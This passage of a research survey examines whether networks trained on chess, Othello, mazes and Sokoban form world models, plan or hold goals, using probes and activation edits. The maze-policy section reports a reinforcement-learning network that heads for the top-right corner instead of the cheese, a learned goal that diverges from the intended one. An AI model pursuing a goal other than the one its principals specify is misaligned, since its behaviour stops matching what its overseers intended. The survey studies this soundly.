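| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 8 million by Stockfish | 99.77% | 64.4% | 98.5% | 66.1% | 99.0% |
| 16 million from Lichess | 99.85% | 48.1% | 95.1% | 41.7% | 94.7% |

None of the networks is sound. Among those trained without a board probe, the one trained on Lichess games with the ordinary objective did best, but the program still defeated it in almost half the games. For comparison, at an error rate of 0.15% per move, only about one in twenty games of average length would contain an illegal move.

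The lower success rates against networks trained on Stockfish and Lichess games don't show that these networks know the rules better. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that networks trained on good games steer play back towards familiar positions, so they started games from random openings absent from the training data. Without these openings, a simpler version of the program, which looks only at the most likely illegal reply, had defeated the Lichess network in just under 40% of games. The rate rose to 66.7% after 20 random moves and 86.4% after 60. A network that applied the rules in general would not be so much easier to defeat after a random opening.

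The high rates for networks trained on all legal tokens are also hard to interpret. These networks have learned no preference for winning, and their games last much longer. Against an opponent that moved at random, games with the Lichess version averaged 132 moves, compared with 50 for the ordinary version. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many networks failed soon after that point. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't use an abstract board independent of the game's length. But the networks learn a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and the vectors for places beyond the longest training game had received no training, so even a network with a perfect procedure for tracking the board might fail there.

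False predictions that the game is over are also hard to interpret. About 70% of the Lichess games end early, usually because a player resigns or the players agree to a draw. Predicting an early end can therefore match what people do, even though the test counts it as a rule violation.

### Whether the predictions depend on the decoded board

Balogh and Jelasity also used their method to test whether the networks' moves depend on the board that a linear probe decodes. If so, misleading the probe should lead to illegal moves. They therefore had the program choose the legal moves that most increased the probe's error. The decoded boards became much less accurate, but the attack was weak. Against the ordinary network trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 54.1% of games, while an opponent moving at random succeeded in 67.3%.

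The decoded board rarely explained the illegal moves this attack produced. For the ordinary networks trained on the three largest sets, only 14% to 19% of those moves would have been legal on the decoded board. Training the probe together with the network raised the probe's accuracy to nearly 100% on these sets but had little effect on how often the attacks succeeded. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the decoded board plays no causal role in predicting the next token.

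This seems to conflict with Karvonen's successful edits, possibly because the two studies examined different layers. Balogh and Jelasity attached their probes to the last layer, after which only a linear map to the token scores remains. Any calculation that turns a board into legal moves has to happen earlier. In Karvonen's smaller network, edits worked about twice as well at the best middle layer as at the last one, and the Othello edits by Hazineh and colleagues had almost no effect in the last two layers. The board decoded at the last layer may be left over from a calculation the network has already finished.

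Another measurement, by Balogh and Jelasity, has the same limitation. They compared the change in the final activations that would improve the next-token prediction with the change that would improve the decoded board. The directions of the two changes were almost perpendicular in every network. But two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly always almost perpendicular, and the result does not show how earlier layers use the board.

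An illegal move can also follow from a correct board if the network applies the rules badly. The most common errors included attempts to move a piece that was blocked or had to stay put to protect the king. Moving a piece that isn't there would be a clearer sign of a wrong board. Toshniwal and colleagues had found a similar pattern in ordinary games. With more data, errors about the kind of piece on a square almost disappeared, but errors about blocked paths and checks persisted. Deleting pieces in the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's networks, as Karvonen did in his, would directly test whether these networks use the board before the final layer.

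## Mazes: the layout and the goal

Unlike a game record, a maze text gives the whole layout. It lists the maze's connections in shuffled order, and the network has to combine them into a route.

Here is a maze of three cells by three. Each cell is named by its row and column, counting from 0 at the top left:

- Connections: (0,2) ↔ (1,2); (2,0) ↔ (1,0); (0,0) ↔ (0,1); (1,1) ↔ (1,0); (2,1) ↔ (2,0); (1,2) ↔ (2,2); (0,1) ↔ (0,2); (1,0) ↔ (0,0)
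- Origin: (1,1)
- Target: (2,2)
- Path: (1,1) (1,0) (0,0) (0,1) (0,2) (1,2) (2,2)

The target is diagonally adjacent to the origin, but the route between them takes six steps. The route forks at (1,0). The way down leads to (2,1), which is next to the target, but a wall separates those two cells. Walls have no tokens of their own, so a wall is a connection missing from the list. The software described in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* picks the origin and target at random, so a network can't learn a fixed location for the target.

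### Decoding the layout from one token

Michael Ivanitskiy and his co-authors looked for the layout inside such networks in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*. Their best network had 9.6 million parameters and learned from mazes with forks. Its loss covered only the path tokens, so it was not trained to predict the list of connections. The researchers recorded the activations at a single token, the marker that opens the path, and trained a linear probe for each side of each cell to detect a wall there. At the second of twelve layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate. Some of this accuracy is trivial, because the outer walls are always there.

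The probes don't show that the network uses the layout. Some other networks in the study solved mazes well even though linear probes couldn't recover the layout from them. In the best network, the layout became easier to decode at the points in training when performance improved most sharply. The paper calls this "suggestive but incomplete" evidence that the representation plays a causal role. Editing the activations would have been a stronger test, but according to Spies and colleagues, the earlier work could not isolate any features with a causal effect.

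The network's paths also give reason for caution. Every path in the training data ends with the target's token, so a network can learn to finish with that token whether or not it has found a way there. On six-by-six mazes, 99.2% of its paths ended at the target, but only 84.0% stayed within the open passages, and the rest went through walls. On seven-by-seven mazes, which were larger than the fully filled mazes in its training data, 98.4% of paths still ended at the target, but only 29.7% were valid.

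### How the network gathers the connections

Spies and colleagues trained stronger networks and examined how these networks build the layout. They closely studied two, which they nicknamed Stan and Terry. Each has six layers and about 19 million parameters. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%. The two differ mainly in how they track token order. Stan adds a learned vector for each place in the sequence, while Terry uses rotary embeddings, which encode the distance between two tokens by rotating the vectors that attention compares.

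In both networks, attention heads in the first layer collect each connection at the semicolon that follows it. From the semicolon, these heads attend one or three places back, where the connection's two cells are. Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads do this, and all four of Terry's. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, one of Stan's three heads mostly collects cells of one colour and the other two mostly collect cells of the other. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so together the heads can collect both ends of a connection.

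To find out how the networks store this information, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after the first layer, then used decision trees to find which learned features indicated that a semicolon followed a particular connection. In Terry, a single feature was nearly always enough. Stan used two features together, a general one that appears at semicolons across all connections and one specific to the connection.

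The attention heads and the features were parts of the same mechanism. When the researchers replaced a head's output at a semicolon with its average output in mazes without that connection, the features for the connection changed. In each part of Stan's grid, the heads that had fetched cells there had the largest effect.

### Walking through a passage that isn't in the text

Opening a passage between (1,1) and (1,2) in the example above would shorten the shortest path to (1,1) (1,2) (2,2). Spies and colleagues made this kind of change inside the networks. They left the text unchanged, switched on the feature for a missing connection at every semicolon, and let the network write its path. They tested each connection on 200 mazes and counted an edit as a success if the path fitted the altered maze. In one case they describe, Terry's path went through a passage that existed only in the edited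 activations.

They also removed connections by setting the corresponding features to zero, which worked less well. They suggest that the networks rely more on the presence of connections than on their absence. This would make sense for texts that list passages and never mention walls. Later layers can use a feature that represents a connection, but the networks don't need a feature to represent a closed passage.

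Differences between the two edits may also explain part of the gap. An added connection has no semicolon of its own, so the researchers had to write its feature at every semicolon in the text. In a full five-by-five maze, that makes 24 copies of a fact that normally appears once. Removing a connection deletes one copy of its feature, but the two cell tokens remain side by side in the text, where later layers may still be able to read them. The mazes used to test removal were also unusual because they needed an additional connection. In a maze without loops, removing a passage on the route would cut the origin off from the target.

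For Stan, this additional connection made every removal fail. Stan's learned position vectors don't work for longer texts, so it can't solve mazes with more connections than it saw in training, with or without the edit. The failures therefore aren't evidence for or against Stan using its connection features.

Adding a connection to Stan's activations succeeded in 35% of cases. This rate is low, but writing the same connection into the text would have made the input too long for Stan to handle. Its later layers can therefore sometimes find a route through a maze with an extra connection if the text doesn't get longer, so at least part of Stan's failure on longer texts must come from how it reads them.

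Stan's two-part code may also explain why earlier edits based on linear probes failed. A probe finds one direction that predicts a connection. In a network like Stan, that direction would mix the specific feature with the general semicolon feature, so an edit along it would disturb both.

### What the network was told

These edits resemble the ones in Othello, but they change information that the input text already contains. Othello-GPT has to compute the colours of discs, whereas the maze network's first layer only moves the connections given in the text to places where later layers can use them.

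The result meets the condition that an equally simple function of the input must not be able to recover a learned world model. A linear function of the raw text can count how often each cell appears, which gives the number of passages at that cell. It can't generally tell which neighbours those passages lead to, because that depends on which tokens occur together. The result only just meets the condition, since a single layer of attention is enough to pair those tokens.

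The route is the only part of the task missing from the text. Stan and Terry solve most mazes, so their later layers must use the connections to make a good choice at each fork. The experiments with added connections show that this choice depends on the stored layout, but they don't show how the networks make it.

### Two meanings of "goal"

Maze texts also name a target cell, which researchers often call the goal. A goal in this sense is part of the input, so the network needs no lasting preference for any particular cell. If the target in the example were (2,0) instead of (2,2), a good network would write the path (1,1) (1,0) (2,0).

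"Goal" can also mean an outcome that training has disposed a system to bring about in many situations, whether or not its input names that outcome. Here, "acquired goal" refers to this meaning, and "named target" refers to an outcome named in the input. The two are hard to distinguish when a system always goes where its input directs it, but the difference shows when they are different places.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network trained to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning rather than prediction, with a reward of +10 each time the mouse reached the cheese. The network is not a sequence model. It sees an image of the whole maze and chooses at each step to move in one of four directions or stay put. In all its training mazes,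 the cheese was within the five-by-five area at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the top right earned much the same reward.

The researchers then placed the cheese elsewhere and examined about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in 71% of them. In many of the others it went toward the top right instead, sometimes when the cheese was only a few squares away. It found its way there through mazes it had not seen before, so it was not just repeating a fixed series of moves.

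A statistical model that used three distances predicted which way the network went with 82.4% accuracy. The network was more likely to go to the cheese if the cheese was near the top-right corner, or if it was few steps from the point where the routes separated. The straight-line distance from that point also mattered, even among cheeses the same number of steps away. Straight-line distance should not affect a network that only weighed the number of steps against the reward.

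### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of values. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels with high values at the grid position corresponding to the cheese. To test what these channels do, they replaced the channels' values with those from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the network mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

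The researchers could also redirect the network by hand. When they set a single activation out of 32,768 to +5.5 in one channel, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. The edit worked best for places near the route to the top right. Changing all eleven channels helped only a little, raising the average per-step probability of following the path to the chosen square from 0.647 to 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

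Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but the channels might equally be described as the network's information about where the cheese is. Changing one of Terry's connection features similarly makes Terry act as if the maze were different, and nobody would call that feature a goal. The network's tendency to approach whatever the channels mark depends on the layers that take them as input, which these edits don't change.

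The researchers had considered this possibility in an earlier blog post, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. They recorded the activations at the start of a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from the activations throughout the maze. The network then mostly ignored the cheese. One of them proposed that the edit might stop the network from detecting cheese at that location, rather than weaken its pursuit of cheese. Two results fit this proposal. The same difference worked in other mazes if their cheese was in the same place, and adding it instead of subtracting it had almost no effect, as expected if the network could already detect the cheese. But the edited network did not always behave as if the maze had no cheese, so the proposal can't be the whole explanation.

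The pull towards the top right is better evidence of a learned goal, because it came from training and nothing in the image marks that area as a destination. But "reach the top right" describes the goal only approximately. In some mazes the network went to neither the cheese nor the corner, and according to the blog post, its goals are richer than a combination of the two.

### Goals in networks trained only to predict

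The simplest kind of goal for a network that learns by prediction is a target named in the text. Maze-solving transformers clearly use the target, since they could not solve nearly all their mazes otherwise, but how they use it is less clear. In the smaller of the two networks that Ivanitskiy and his co-authors examined, one attention head consistently attended to the marker just after the target. They suggested that a later head uses this to look up the target when the path forks or ends, but did not test the idea. Spies and colleagues edited connections but did not edit targets.

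More direct evidence comes from a large language model, though this model had also been trained to follow instructions. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave the model programming tasks with several steps. They found 122 attention heads whose outputs encode the next step before the model starts to write it. When they copied this encoding from a Python task into an unfinished C++ program, the model carried out the same step in C++ in up to 96% of cases. They propose that the model repeatedly looks back at the task description and compares it with what it has written so far. It does not seem to carry the goal over from one token to the next. The researchers could switch the model to a different step midway by changing what the heads took from the description, so the goal still depends on the input while the model is writing.

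A network can also learn a destination that its input never mentions. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* uses random walks on a grid that must return to their starting point after exactly 20 steps. The network sees only the first few steps and predicts the next one. If a walk begins with five steps to the right, 15 steps remain, and the correct probabilities for the next step are 4/9 for left, 1/9 for right and 2/9 each for up and down. Small transformers learned to predict these walks as accurately as possible. The starting point acts as a destination that isn't in the input, so the network must have stored it in its weights. But the destination is a property of the walks, and a network has to account for it, as well as the walker's position, to predict them correctly.

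The data can also come from agents that pursue different goals at different times. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict the actions and next observations of agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. The training data had no labels for which locations an agent was trying to reach, or in what order. Linear probes could nevertheless decode the location an agent was currently heading for, and the probes' confidence increased as the agent's movements gave more evidence. The networks had inferred a latent variable that helps to predict an agent's behaviour, as networks trained on chess do with player strength.

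Kobayashi and colleagues also used the networks to produce actions. They kept each network's weights fixed and trained a small linear controller for each location, which modifies the activations halfway through the network. By switching on the controllers in the right order, they got the networks to complete longer tasks, with combinations of locations that had not occurred in training. The networks had therefore learned behaviour that an experimenter could direct towards a goal. However, the experimenter chose the goals, and the controllers were trained on examples labelled with the correct location. Those examples also came from more skilful agents than the original training data did, so some of the success may be due to the controllers.

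These studies show that networks trained to predict can follow a named target, learn where a process tends to end, and infer what an agent is trying to reach. In each, the goal belongs to the text, process or agent that the network predicts. None shows a network favouring an outcome other than the one its input indicates, as the maze policy did when it passed the cheese on its way to the corner.

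The experiments by Spies and colleagues don't rule out that a network trained only on maze texts could acquire a similar pull without receiving a reward. The policy was drawn to the corner because the cheese was always there in its training mazes, and maze texts could contain the same ambiguity. The targets in the texts used by Spies and colleagues could be anywhere in the maze, so nothing in training favored one area. If every target in the training texts were at the top right, a network might learn to write paths that lead there even when the text named a target somewhere else.

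## Whether game-playing networks look ahead

Strong chess players often choose a move by working out what would follow. The networks described so far represent a board or a maze, and some choose well, but the experiments don't show how they use the position to choose a move. Researchers have studied this mainly in networks that learned from rewards or search results rather than from records of moves.

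*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a chess puzzle to show what looking ahead involves. White's only winning move puts a knight on g6, where a pawn can take it. Black has to take the knight, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

A network looks ahead if it internally represents later moves and uses them to choose its current one. Suppose a chess network moves its knight to g6. A model of the current position is enough to determine that the move is legal, but not that it is good. If the network were looking ahead, it would represent the rook's later move to h4, and that representation would make it more likely to choose the knight move now. The network might instead choose the knight move because of a learned pattern, for example that giving up a piece near the enemy king has often won. Or a separate program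 could search for the move by playing out many continuations and having the network rate the resulting positions.

A network could look ahead by representing one good continuation without comparing it with alternatives. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best.

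### Later moves inside Leela

The puzzle comes from a study of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and on its own it still reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess. It receives the current board as input, so it doesn't have to work out the position from a game record. Each of the 64 squares has its own place in the transformer, so the researchers could examine activations square by square.

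Leela's networks learn from games that the engine plays against itself. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the engine's search visits some moves more often than others, and that training pushes the network's probability for each move towards that move's share of the visits. The version in these studies learned from searches by an earlier network. Because the training target contains the result of looking ahead, a network that does some looking ahead internally can match it better.

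Many good chess moves need no look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues selected positions where it was likely to matter. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line for both players. They discarded puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve. They also discarded those that the main network got wrong, since there was no reason to expect that network to represent the best line. About 22,500 remained. These studies count each player's turn as one move, so the third move in a line is the second by the player who starts it, such as the rook's move to h4.

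For each puzzle, the researchers slightly changed the position, for example by removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected the main network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the main network on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square at one layer with those from the changed position. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move.

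In layer 10, replacing the activations at the destination of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also measured the effect at 61 other squares, leaving out the changed square and the destination of the first move. The largest of these effects in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12 often attends from the destination of the first move to the destination of the third, which brings information about the later move from h4 back to g6. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting only the weight that links these two destinations to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

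Other heads attend between squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. The researchers blocked the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information away from that piece's destination. In 60% of the puzzles with longer lines of play, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network thus seems to use these heads to work out what the piece would do once it arrived.

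The researchers also trained a probe to find the destination of the third move. It compares the activations at the first move's destination, t₁, with those at every square y:

score(y) = h(y)ᵀ Uᵀ V h(t₁)

Here h is the vector of activations at a square, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. After layer 12, the probe gave the correct square the highest score 92% of the time, compared with 15% when the network had random weights. The test used only difficult puzzles that the network solves and that have a single best line, so it doesn't show how often the network represents later moves in ordinary positions.

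The probe could be detecting squares that already matter in the present position, since a square from which a rook would threaten the king is important before the rook gets there. The attention-head results make this less likely to be the whole explanation, because the choice of first move depends on information passing from the later square to the earlier one. A more demanding test would be to write a different third move into the activations and check whether the network then chooses a first move that prepares for it.

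### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network's look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves in a line of play, which are the player's third and fourth. The probes were less accurate for later moves. Their accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still above that for a random network, so the reported look-ahead of "up to seven moves" is weak at the seventh move.

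The results also depended on the kind of line. Replacing the activations at the destination of the fifth move had a strong effect when the opponent captured the piece that made the first move and then the piece that made the third. It had hardly any effect when the fifth move captured the piece the opponent had just moved. The head in layer 12 responded to the same arrangement of squares at moves 1 to 3 and at moves 3 to 5, which suggests the network reuses one mechanism at different distances ahead. This head mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, and another head was more active in other lines.

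To test whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, each with its own follow-up. The network gave each first move a probability of about one half. When Cruz disrupted the activations at the square where one line's follow-up lands, the first move of the other line often became more likely. This is consistent with the network comparing the two lines, but its probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that makes one of the two leading moves less likely tends to make the other more likely, even if the network never compares them.

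The role of the opponent's replies is less clear. Cruz's probes found information about these replies, but disrupting a reply's destination square had no significant direct effect in any group of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of these positions. Cruz acknowledges that his experiments can't determine whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

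### Correct lines that the network rejects

A network can represent a winning line and still choose another move. Sandmann and colleagues passed the activations after each layer of the same network directly to the output stage, skipping the remaining layers, to get move probabilities. In many puzzles, the correct move had the highest probability at an intermediate layer, but the complete network chose a different move.

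They collected 8,648 of these puzzles with filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, and repeated the earlier tests. The destination of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and probes found that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. The correct line included a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles. In 68.3%, the network chose a quiet move instead.

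Sandmann and colleagues attribute these errors to a learned preference for safe play, which grows stronger in the last layers. They used ordinary positions to estimate a direction in the activations that makes the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats. When they pushed the activations the opposite way at layer 13, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

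The edit also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so it did more than uncover answers the network had already computed. Because puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, a push towards aggressive moves will produce more correct answers whether or not the network has worked out the line. The attention weight in layer 12 gives more direct evidence of look-ahead. The researchers set it to zero in puzzles where they could detect look-ahead and where the correct move still ranked first just before the final layer. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, which shows that in at least those cases the network had found it partly through look-ahead and then chosen a different move.

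When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the rejected solutions, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so the training target doesn't explain the error. They suggest that a preference for safe moves works well in the positions the network trained on and carries over to rare positions where that preference fails.

### Planning in Sokoban

The experiments on Leela mostly disrupt information about later moves. In the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers have inserted a different plan into a network, which then carried it out.

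A Sokoban player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one against a wall can make the level impossible to finish. The networks learned from rewards, which in Taufeeque and colleagues' version were +10 for finishing a level, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for removing one and −0.1 for every step. The networks had no built-in planning program or simulator of the game. Their architecture does suit repeated calculation, because its three recurrent layers carry activations from one step to the next and run three times before each action.

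In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained linear probes to decode, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The decoded directions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

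The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They edited its activations to mark the short route's squares as ones that it would never use again, and to add an arrow at the start of the long route. The table gives the share of levels that the network then solved by the long route, with edits along random directions for comparison:

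| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Success with random directions varied widely between sets, but the probe directions did better on average at every layer. The decoded plan also changed to the long route after the edit. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, mostly examples in which it drops a route that turns out to be blocked or switches to a better one.

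These levels were simple and hand-made. Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult ones and could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Their edits to a box's direction changed the network's action as intended 49.3% of the time. The rate was 82.5% when they counted success in any alternative direction that didn't obviously get the box stuck. If they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

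The network sometimes walked in circles before pushing a box, and its decoded plan changed 60% faster while it did. The extra steps give it more computation before a push it can't undo.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, traced how the network builds a plan. Certain channels, each a grid of activations laid over the level, mark the squares from which the player or a box will move in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what 59 of these channels had carried over from the previous step, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 chosen at random from the 59.

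The weights between these channels extend routes one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. If a route runs into a wall, the activations there become negative. The same weights pass the negative values back along the route and erase its last few squares, so another route can replace it. When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

These weights encode how each push changes a box's position, which is part of the rule for getting from one state to the next. Multiplying them by 1.4 let a network trained on 10-by-10 grids solve a 40-by-40 level. The researchers found similar channels and weights in four other networks.

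The group's 2024 study had found no sign that the network scores several plans and picks the best, though the group had low confidence in this conclusion. A network can settle on a plan by suppressing weaker routes, without giving each a separate score.

### Networks trained on recorded moves

None of this shows that predicting recorded moves is enough to produce look-ahead, because Leela learned from the results of search and the Sokoban networks learned from rewards. There seems to be no published causal test of look-ahead in a network trained only on game records. Karvonen's chess networks would be good candidates, but his experiments dealt with the board and the players' strength. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers can sometimes decode a language model's later tokens in advance, but that doesn't show that the model uses this information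 to choose the current token.

The chess network Maia-3 learned to imitate human players. It receives the board and a skill rating instead of a game record. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) removed each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads in turn at ratings from 700 to 2500. As the rating rose, the heads that mattered for forks lay deeper in the network, by an average of 0.52 to 0.88 layers depending on the piece.

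This shift doesn't seem to reflect how far ahead a player must look. Litman compared the shift for a puzzle's solution with the shift for the network's best other move in the same position. The extra shift was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for checkmates in two and 0.12 for checkmates in three, with overlapping margins of error. For sacrifices it was indistinguishable from zero. But how deep in the network a calculation happens is only indirect evidence of its content, and these measurements don't test whether Maia-3 represents later moves.

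In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to mark the best next move on a picture of a chess puzzle. It found the correct move in 56.0% of new puzzles, compared with 18.6% for copying the move from the most similar training position. The generator therefore did more than recall similar positions, but it could have relied on general patterns rather than looking ahead. Every training example is a winning move that a chess engine has verified, whereas records of people's games also include routine moves and blunders.

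In a separate experiment, the researchers used two corridors that were identical except for a wall some distance down one of them. The wall had no effect on a network trained only on the first step if it was more than two cells away. With the same amount of training, a network that learned to draw the whole route responded to walls up to twelve cells away. A network trained only on correct first moves can therefore fail to learn to use distant information that those moves depend on, although longer training might reduce the difference.

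### What planning adds to a model of the state

A network can model the state accurately even when planning wouldn't help it. In the random games Othello-GPT learned from, every legal move is equally likely to come next, so looking ahead can't improve the prediction.

To plan, a network also needs a way to work out how actions change the state, a basis for favouring some outcomes, and a way to let those outcomes guide its present action. The Sokoban studies found parts of each: weights that extend a route, activations that spread back from the targets, and channels that turn the route into the next step. Leela gets some chess puzzles wrong even though it has represented the winning line, because that line fails to guide its present move.

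When a network predicts human games, later moves matter only to the extent that they affect what the players do. A strong player's sacrifice may be hard to predict without working out the follow-up, so look-ahead could improve the network's predictions. But if a weak player would probably miss the sacrifice, the best prediction gives it a low probability, even if the network has represented the whole winning line. This kind of look-ahead would help the network predict the player's move without making it tend to play the winning move itself.

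## Why next-token training produces features the next token does not need

Othello-GPT represents nearly all the discs on the board, including many that don't affect which moves are legal now. This is puzzling because the loss at each position in the record depends only on the probability the network gives to the next token.

The explanation is that training does not adjust each position separately. Rofin and colleagues distinguish three routes by which training can shape a feature at one position in a sequence:

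- In direct learning, the feature helps to predict the token that comes next.
- In pre-caching, the feature helps to predict a later token. Attention heads at later positions read the activations at this position, so errors in later predictions can change what the network computes here.
- In circuit sharing, the network needs the feature at a different position. A transformer runs the same weights at every position, so weights that learn to compute a feature where it is useful also compute it elsewhere.

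Suppose the colour of the disc on D4 does not affect which moves are legal after 20 moves but does after 21. The network may still learn to compute the colour at position 20. In pre-caching, an attention head at position 21 fetches the colour from position 20, so the error in predicting move 22 trains the network to compute it there. In circuit sharing, the network works out the colour from scratch at position 21 and tends to do so at position 20 too, because both positions use the same weights.

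### Splitting the training signal

Training changes a network's weights according to the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight. Let Lⱼ be the loss on the prediction made at position j. To study a feature at position i and layer k, Rofin and colleagues calculate the gradient of each Lⱼ twice. The first calculation is the ordinary one, ∇Lⱼ. The second, written here as ∇Lⱼ*, treats the residual stream at that position and layer as a constant, so no training signal passes back through it. The three components are then

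direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ*

pre-cached = Σⱼ﹥ᵢ (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ*)

shared = Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ*

The direct component is the part of the gradient that comes from the loss on the next token and passes through the chosen activations at position i. The pre-cached component also passes through those activations, but comes from the losses on later tokens. The shared component is the part that doesn't pass through them. The three add up exactly to the ordinary gradient, because activations at position i can't affect earlier predictions.

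To find out which component produced a feature, the researchers fully train a network and fit a linear probe for the feature. They then retrain the network from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. At each step, they calculate whether each component moves the value along the probe's direction towards or away from its final value. The sum over all steps is the component's influence, which is positive if the component helped to form the feature on balance.

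The shared component includes all signals that bypass the chosen activations, even those from later tokens that train the network to prepare information at other positions. So the network may still need pre-caching even when the shared influence is large.

### Counting before the count matters

Rofin and colleagues first tested the method on a task called Majority. Each sequence starts with ten tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of three. The next ten tokens repeat whichever token appeared most often in the first ten or, if there was a tie, are drawn from the tied tokens.

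For example, the first half might be B, A, B, C, B, A, C, B, A, B. B occurs most often, so the second half is all Bs. B is already the most frequent token after four tokens, but the fifth is still equally likely to be A, B or C. Knowing the most frequent token so far therefore doesn't help the network predict the next one until it has read the tenth token.

Probes could still decode the leading token from activations in the first half. To find out why, the researchers blocked pre-caching in some networks. In others, they blocked circuit sharing by using separate weights for the two halves. The feature was least reliable when they blocked both, and allowing either one made it more reliable. In an ordinary network, most of the influence in the first half came from circuit sharing. This makes sense because an attention head that can find the leader after ten tokens by averaging over all earlier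 tokens also runs after four.

Pre-caching matters more in a harder version of the task, where the second half repeats the token that most often followed A in the first half. One solution is to mark each position where the previous token was A, so that a later attention head can collect the tokens at those positions. The mark never helps predict the next token, so direct learning cannot produce it at any position for circuit sharing to spread to others. Ordinary networks predicted the first token of the second half with 99% accuracy, while networks without pre-caching reached 76%. In the simpler task, blocking only pre-caching had left accuracy at 100%.

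### Othello discs that don't matter yet

For Othello, Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer network on about five million random games. They classed a disc as useful for the next token if changing its colour would change the set of legal moves. Probes recovered the useful discs better than the others at every layer, and the gap grew in deeper layers. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each component:

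| Component | Discs that affect the legal moves | Discs that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For discs that don't affect the legal moves, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, but the other two influences are positive. The network therefore also learns these discs, but with a weaker overall signal.

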